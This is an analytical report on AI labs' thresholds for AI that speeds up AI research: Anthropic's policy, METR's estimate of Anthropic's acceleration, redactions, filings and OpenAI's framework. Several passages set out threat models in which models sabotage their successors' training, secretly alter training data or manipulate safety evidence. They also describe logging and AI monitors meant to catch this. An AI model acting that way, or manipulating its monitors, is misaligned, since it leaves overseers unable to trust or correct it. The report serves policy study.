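2. *Acceleration.* AI capabilities as a whole are improving dramatically faster, for reasons that probably relate to automated AI research. This requires all of the following:
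   - The company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions.
   - That is also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models.
   - Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or higher productivity in general.
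   - If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The substitution route depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could reach the threshold this way without dismissing anyone. If its researchers cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. Anthropic could also reach the threshold this way while progress was still slow, for instance if a shortage of chips for experiments held back both people and models. It could reach the threshold by the acceleration route while people still did part of the work.

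The condition on causes is fairly weak, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. The condition on further acceleration is stronger. If the company doubled its pace purely by buying more chips, it would not meet the threshold, although its staff would have just as little time to examine each new model.

The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, before any finished model shows the doubling. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic relied on these words in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

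### Why doubling progress turns 9-fold into 81-fold

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A company that fits two such years of progress into one achieves an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Improvements multiply, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the gain. If the baseline is a 9-fold gain per year, a yearly gain of *G* is log *G* / log 9 times the baseline pace. Doubling the pace therefore requires an 81-fold yearly gain. An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the baseline pace, and a 27-fold gain is 1.5 times.

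This also shows why doubling researchers' productivity is much less than the policy requires. Better researchers, human or AI, mainly improve algorithms. If computing power still only triples each year, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

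Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress may take far more than three times the research effort when chips for experiments are scarce. If each doubling of effort gives 0.4 of a doubling in research speed, as in the earlier illustration, a company that doubled its researchers' productivity would improve its algorithms about 32% faster. Its overall yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to about 13-fold, which is a pace only 16% above the baseline. To reach 81-fold, it would have to raise productivity almost sixteenfold.

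The 0.4 is an assumption, and a higher value would bring the threshold closer. If progress sped up in proportion to research effort, a threefold rise in productivity would be enough. At any of these values, doubling researchers' output, as Kwa's economic argument implied Anthropic's coding agents did, would not reach the threshold. A smaller speedup can still matter, since progress at 1.5 times the old rate cuts the time for checking each model by a third. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder safeguards, but version 3.4 contains none for automated research.

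### The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

A separate threshold covers the harm that a model could do from inside. Anthropic introduced it in version 3.0 as "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and by July had renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to AI systems that:

- people rely on heavily
- have extensive access to sensitive assets
- have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive.

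Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because these models could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Later it might apply to AI systems in government.

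Two of the three conditions describe the model's position, and the third requires only moderate ability. A model in a sealed test environment might be able to replace the entire research staff and still not meet this threshold, while a much weaker model could meet it if it reviewed most changes to the company's training code and people seldom checked its decisions.

The threshold also doesn't require evidence of misalignment. It is enough that the system could do the damage if something directed it towards that goal, on purpose or by accident. The original name made this clearer, because the threshold is about the opportunity for sabotage, whatever the model's goals.

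It is hard to tell when a company has reached the threshold, because Version 3.4 gives no figures for heavy reliance or extensive access, and both usually grow gradually. Two careful people could disagree by months about when the same company reached it. Such a disagreement matters little at present because reaching the threshold mainly requires Anthropic to report. It would matter much more if Anthropic had to restrict the model.

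### What Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to everyone

Since version 3.0, the policy has listed two sets of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its rivals do. The second set is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to carry it out alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
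|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage. Limited abilities may be enough at first; later the argument will probably need restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive |
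| Automated AI research | Run ambitious security projects; log all critical development work; test alignment systematically; find more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside testers do; publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that not even state-backed teams can misuse or steal the models for catastrophic harm, that insiders cannot either, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

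Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most on security. It recommends that the industry adopt protection roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, with controls on insiders that would bind even the chief executive, while its own plan is to run research projects to improve security. It had launched these "moonshot" projects by April 2026, but a project can meet its goals and still leave the model weights open to theft by a state.

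The most relevant of Anthropic's own plans for internal deployment is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything". It would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. For example, if a model secretly altered the training data for its successor, the change should appear in the logs and a second model should flag it.

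Such logs would make sabotage much harder to hide and let investigators reconstruct what had happened. But logging does not stop an action under way, and the plan relies on AI to read logs that no human team could. Anthropic warns in its industry recommendations that at this stage AI systems may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The same concern applies to the models that read the logs. Since people at Anthropic see only a tiny fraction of the work that its monitoring software flags, oversight depends almost entirely on how well the software selects what they see.

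Anthropic has finished one of the planned measures. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its goal in October, almost three months early, for finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It used an automated system, which it compared with the combined findings of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. This work helps protect against malicious users, but it gives little information about whether a research model could sabotage its successor.

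Most of these plans are goals that the company is pursuing anyway, but crossing the research threshold can also trigger outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, at least one independent organisation must see the fuller version and publish an assessment. Separate rules determine which internal models the reports must cover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

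Crossing the threshold may also oblige the company to delay, depending on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and delay until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must match their precautions, and delay until it does.

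Neither rule applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, so the policy requires no delay in what may well be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in circumstances that neither rule covers. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies the two columns by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. The careful company also loses its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could be less safe than if the careful company had kept going. When it made the change, Anthropic wrote that this situation had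 not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument holds only if competitors would continue, a pause would not persuade them or their governments to stop, and the careful company does enough good at the frontier to outweigh the risk that its own models add. The last condition is the hardest to check from outside, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in believing it is met.

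In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added reasons from experience. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and RAND judged the highest of its own security levels to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

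Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and stresses that his views are his own, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old commitments also distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, but he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

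Even if one rejects the collective-action argument, a harsher consequence gives a company that applies its own trigger a stronger reason not to notice that the trigger has been met. One answer is a milder consequence, which Anthropic chose. Another is to have an outside party decide whether the trigger has been met, but in early 2026 no established organisation was doing this, and Karnofsky considered outside review too experimental to require below a very high threshold.

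### The dispute over version 3.0

The main criticism is that Anthropic weakened a promise just as it was about to matter. Williams and Freund are particularly concerned about the pause commitment. Under that commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They think the reaction would be much weaker if Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a risk report and then justified going ahead. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

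Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks its most important soft commitments are the risk reports, the roadmap of safety goals and the requirement for senior approval. He also thinks the document fails to reflect the risks of powerful AI, especially in automated research.

Others felt misled. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter had quoted, replied that he had only explained what the policy required at the time, and that the policy had clearly stated when the company would pause. The commenter compared the company to a website that promises never to share private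 messages, then changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows this, and shares them.

The comparison fairly reflects how people understood the promise, but it reflects the text less accurately. The text had always allowed for revision, and version 2.2 included the escape clause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave, but he denies that voluntary pauses were ever a main aim of such policies, which he helped METR develop in 2023. He saw them as a way to push companies into building safeguards and to test rules that governments could later adopt.

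His reply to the wider criticism is that the old commitment would not have worked. He sees no way to protect weights against states within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He does not believe a voluntary policy would lead any frontier company to do this on its own. In his view, a pause without compelling evidence of danger would look like a false alarm, and some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He thinks companies respond better to ambitious but achievable goals, just as a runner does better trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

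Some evidence supports this. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests much harder to evade, which was a difficult but achievable goal. He reports that planning for the higher security levels, which were not achievable, lacked the same urgency. However, one company is a small sample, and the account comes from the person who designed the replacement policy.

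Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the new version. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company then published in a structured way. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither would have slowed it much in a race, so the collective-action argument does not explain why it left them out. They also think a company that says only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation.

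In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act without having committed to do so in advance. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because a model that customers cannot use may still help build the next one.

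## Measuring whether Anthropic crossed its threshold in 2026

Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research by using AI to double the pace of its progress. Nobody can observe that pace directly, so during 2026 the company estimated it from staff opinions, test scores and forecasts. METR reviewed both risk reports that Anthropic published that year, and each time criticised how the company presented its evidence.

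### The staff survey in the February report

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic kept much of the evidence internal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

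METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A small sample leaves a lot of room for error. If, for example, 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think that it could, at the usual 95% confidence level. Coarse answer options also lose information, because an employee would answer "no" whether the model saved an hour a week or tripled the speed of the work.

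METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported a model automating such a field. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer answer options and report more leading indicators, which are measures that show a change in the pace of progress before it appears in finished models.

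The objection looks stronger in hindsight. METR later dated Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, so the company had probably been accelerating for about four months when it published the February report. A survey about replacing researchers was a poor way to detect that acceleration, even if AI did not cause much of it.

### "Less than a factor of 2" in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, found it noticeably less confident in that rating. Models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further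 improvement.

Anthropic wrote publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

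A company progressing at 1.97 times its old rate needs about six months to make what used to be a year's progress, only about three days longer than it would need at exactly twice the old rate. No existing measurement is precise enough to detect a difference nearly that small. The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

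METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. These views are compatible, since a claim with a one-in-three chance of being true is plausible but unlikely.

The case shows how much the burden of proof matters. Anthropic said privately that it could not rule out having crossed the threshold. Before the February rewrite, that would have counted as crossing it, but under the new rule it triggered no requirements.

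Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had invited it in for a larger study.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out that study between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It also saw the scores of unreleased models and some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased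 models.

METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic issued the invitation while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

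Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Invited assessments are limited because the company can withdraw a question at any time before the assessor answers it.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines scores from many tests into one scale. It assumes that a model of capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* will get a score of about

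score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* reflects how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough tests overlap, and to add harder tests as models improve.

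METR then compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this scale in a baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, and in a second period that began in October 2025. Its central estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, meaning that the models climbed 1.9 times as fast in the second period as in the first.

| What METR estimated | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 |
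| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range when METR varied its method of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If we treat the interval loosely as a range of probabilities, the true figure has about a 40% chance of exceeding 2. The interval describes only the scatter of the scores around the trend. METR's choice of method made a larger difference, since at 1.1 the company would hardly have accelerated, and at 2.9 it would be far past the threshold.

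The lower figure for all developers raises another doubt, because part of the 1.9 may reflect how Anthropic's models compare with others on these particular tests. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Someone who saw only public models could have concluded that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders using public test scores would therefore have had trouble telling when the company reached such a threshold.

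The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline begins at almost the same time, so it compares Anthropic's recent pace with a period that was already fast. Multiplying the two accelerations gives a recent pace about 3.6 times that of 2022 to early 2024. This estimate is rough because one figure describes the best models from any company and the other describes Anthropic's.

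The change in 2024 also shows that the pace of progress can nearly double without AI doing the research. Under a threshold based only on pace, that change would have counted as a sign of automated research, which is why Anthropic's policy also takes causes into account.

Anthropic's tests were increasingly ones that models had nearly mastered, which makes the recent trend harder to measure. With *a* = 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a test whose difficulty matches its starting ability. If the model starts four units above the test's difficulty, the same gain raises its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

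All these figures concern "well-specified tasks", whose answers a computer or a person can easily check. In its study of the earlier acceleration, Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Much of research consists of such tasks, including choosing which idea to test.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic had given a similar account in August. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speedup in 2025, but believed its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

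The 80% matters because the policy has two baselines. Progress at 1.9 times the historical rate is just short of a doubling. But progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would run at about 1.2 times the historical rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and the actual pace is 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate to meet this second condition.

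The calculation assumes that the company's other sources of faster progress would have lasted. If progress would have slowed without AI, then AI is responsible for more of the current pace than the calculation implies, and the company is closer to the threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her summary of the policy uses only one of the two baselines, the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, which makes the threshold easier to cross than it is with both.

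Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace to double. Algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, in line with the tripling in Anthropic's 9-fold example. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If researchers' work and chips for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the work, so the work must increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

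Even that would not be enough for long, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI must supply an ever larger boost to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current boost at perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but METR complained in February that people judge such boosts badly, and an informal report deserves no more trust than a survey. Kwa's earlier analysis of code volume implied a boost of more than twofold from coding agents alone, which is consistent with a tenfold boost but also with much smaller ones.

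Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

When AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to buy more chips, because otherwise the researchers would have more ideas than they could test. If labour triples and computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. If both triple, progress is three times as fast, and the chips account for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that, after allowing for the extra chips, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

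METR's finding about training compute does not answer this if Anthropic used the extra chips for experiments. But any chips the company bought because AI had sped up its researchers are partly an effect of AI, so the two shares can overlap. A share of, say, 45% would not necessarily take Anthropic below its threshold either, since automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The distinction matters more for regulators, and Tadepalli argues that it favours rules that restrict the computing power companies use for research.

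### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, to state whether its findings depended on that material, and to publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. Readers therefore know where material was removed and that it included most of METR's best evidence.

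The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers can follow the argument from the index, but they cannot see why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. They also cannot check METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters because, under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

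Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a description of how it sped up its research could help a less careful company do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism, whether or not it intended this. Full publication might not have settled whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

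### What AI could not yet do alone

A doubled pace does not mean AI can do research by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Anthropic likewise judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

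AI can speed up research substantially without having any good ideas. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long as before (40% + 6%), so researchers can finish more than twice as many projects in the same time. These two judgements are therefore strong evidence against AI having crossed Anthropic's threshold by replacing all researchers, but much weaker evidence against it having done so by doubling the pace.

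They do cast some doubt on Cotra's tenfold boost. By Amdahl's law, even instant engineering would make researchers in the same example only 2.5 times as productive. A tenfold boost is possible only if the work that AI does not speed up takes less than a tenth of the original time. If the boost is real, either engineering was a larger part of the job than it appears, or AI is already helping people choose and judge ideas, even though it cannot yet do the most important research alone.

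### The securities filings

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The next version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), followed on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment mainly as a financial update with some new text on AI safety.

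In the new text, Anthropic admitted that it had already failed at least once to recognise such an acceleration in time, and warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

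Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, the difference would confuse anyone who read only the system card. Acceleration is a trend across several models, so assessing one model cannot show whether a company has accelerated.

The choice of document may also have affected the wording. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to warn investors of every serious risk, since they could later complain that it had hidden one, whereas a system card accompanies a product that the company wants people to use. No regulator had checked the claim either; the prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has passed judgement on its accuracy.

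### Why lagging indicators set off a trigger late

Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which move only after a change in the pace of progress has reached finished models. Test scores, the main example, measure the result that matters, but only after the research that produced it.

Suppose a company's research pace doubles on 1 January. The index had been rising 10 points a year and will rise 20 once the faster research reaches finished models, which takes four months. Individual models also score up to 3 points above or below the trend by chance, so the company waits for a gap of 6 points before concluding that the trend has changed. The gap grows by 10 points a year from 1 May, so the company recognises the change a little over seven months later, in December. By then it has done nearly two years' worth of ordinary research in about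 eleven months, with safeguards designed for the old pace.

These numbers are invented, but the delay at Anthropic was similarly long. METR dated the faster trend from October 2025 and published its estimate in November 2026. If acceleration keeps increasing, a delay of the same length matters more each time because more progress happens during it.

Leading indicators, such as how much work AI does for researchers or how fast they complete experiments, could provide an earlier warning. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since a leading indicator in the private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 and METR's estimate from test scores three months later was 1.9. However, one close match does not show that the method is reliable. Other early measures would have been misleading. For example, the amount of code each engineer produced rose many times over while progress at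 most roughly doubled.

### What forecasts add and what they cost

A company can avoid the delay by acting on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows. This helps because safeguards take time to build. If the company in the example needed six months to set up better monitoring, waiting for test scores would have left it without that monitoring until the following June. With an accurate forecast six months ahead, it could have had the monitoring ready when the acceleration began.

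Forecasts can also be dangerously wrong by underestimating acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration in 2026, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Anthropic had relied on those forecasts, it would have acted no sooner than it did by relying on test scores.

Outsiders can check a measured trend against the data, but they have little evidence for checking a company's private expectations. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. A company could forecast slow progress to avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold, or fast progress to impress investors, for a long time before anyone proved it wrong.

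False alarms also do harm. If Anthropic declares a doubling that never arrives, it will have put effort into safeguards before it needed them, and people may take its next warning less seriously. The harm is fairly small when a threshold mainly requires logging and reports. It would be much greater if reaching the threshold stopped research, and a company would then want far stronger evidence before acting.

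Forecasts are more trustworthy if the forecaster records them with numbers and dates and an outside evaluator compares them with the results. METR could make this comparison for the forecasts it saw if Anthropic lets it return and publish how accurate they were.

### What changed after Anthropic met the threshold

The immediate effects were small. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news page or its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report.

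The policy attaches plans to this threshold, including records of all critical development work and systematic tests for misalignment. Anthropic had already begun some of this work, so meeting the threshold added urgency but little new work. In the same filing, the company gave a good reason for that urgency, which is that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, and people may find them difficult to understand or control.

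It is less clear whether the decision triggers outside review, which is required when a risk report with important omissions covers a model over the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on expected models and its overall pace, and had just said that its newest released model was not over the threshold. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold for months without having a model that requires the review.

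The determination did not restrict how Anthropic's researchers could use Claude. The policy's rules on delay depend on what competitors are doing, and the filing did not commit the company to slowing its research. On 12 September, while METR was still working inside the company, Dario Amodei had publicly called for the whole industry to slow down.

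## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that improves AI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but neither uses Anthropic's doubling test. OpenAI has one level that a model can reach long before the pace of progress doubles, and a second that requires progress to be five times as fast. Google's first level requires AI progress to have accelerated "substantially", which Google does not quantify. Both companies' rules cover some models that are never released outside the company.

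### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was part of a broader category called "model autonomy" until April 2025, when OpenAI separated it because AI capabilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how it complies with new laws, which describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

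A model reaches High self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs:

- *Leading indicator.* The model works as a superhuman research scientist.
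- *Lagging indicator.* The model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

The two levels are far apart. Anthropic's 9-fold example assumes that computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of all progress. On that assumption, if every researcher gains an assistant as productive as they are, research labour doubles. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithms then improve about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55) with no extra chips, and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be five times as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, because the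 average of 1 and 9 is 5. A company that used to make a 9-fold gain each year would then make a 59,049-fold gain (9^5) each year. Other assumptions would change these figures, but the two levels would still be far apart.

The choice of baseline raises the upper level further, because progress had already sped up in April 2024 and most of OpenAI's baseline year was therefore fast. The lagging indicator would also be met late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations by then, more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace.

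### The safeguards at each level

At High, the self-improvement category requires only security controls, which must be in place while the model is still in development. They include limiting access by job, having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, monitoring around the clock and hiring outside auditors. The controls mainly defend against people who might steal or tamper with the model.

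If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Its examples include a second AI system that supervises the model's actions, logs that the model cannot edit, and limits on the model's credentials and internet access. The self-improvement category oddly lacks this requirement, even though a model that does research is especially likely to have wide access to the company's systems.

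The framework's treatment of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction, may narrow the gap. OpenAI lists this ability as a subject for further research, and one "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above in any tracked category. But OpenAI has not said that this report must be completed before the model is used internally.

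OpenAI keeps the High requirements modest because it considers that level an early milestone. By then, the company should have made significant progress on the safety research and security that it will need at Critical. This reasoning works if progress from High to Critical is slow. If the research feedback loop is strong, that progress could be fast, and a misaligned model could sabotage research well before it reached Critical.

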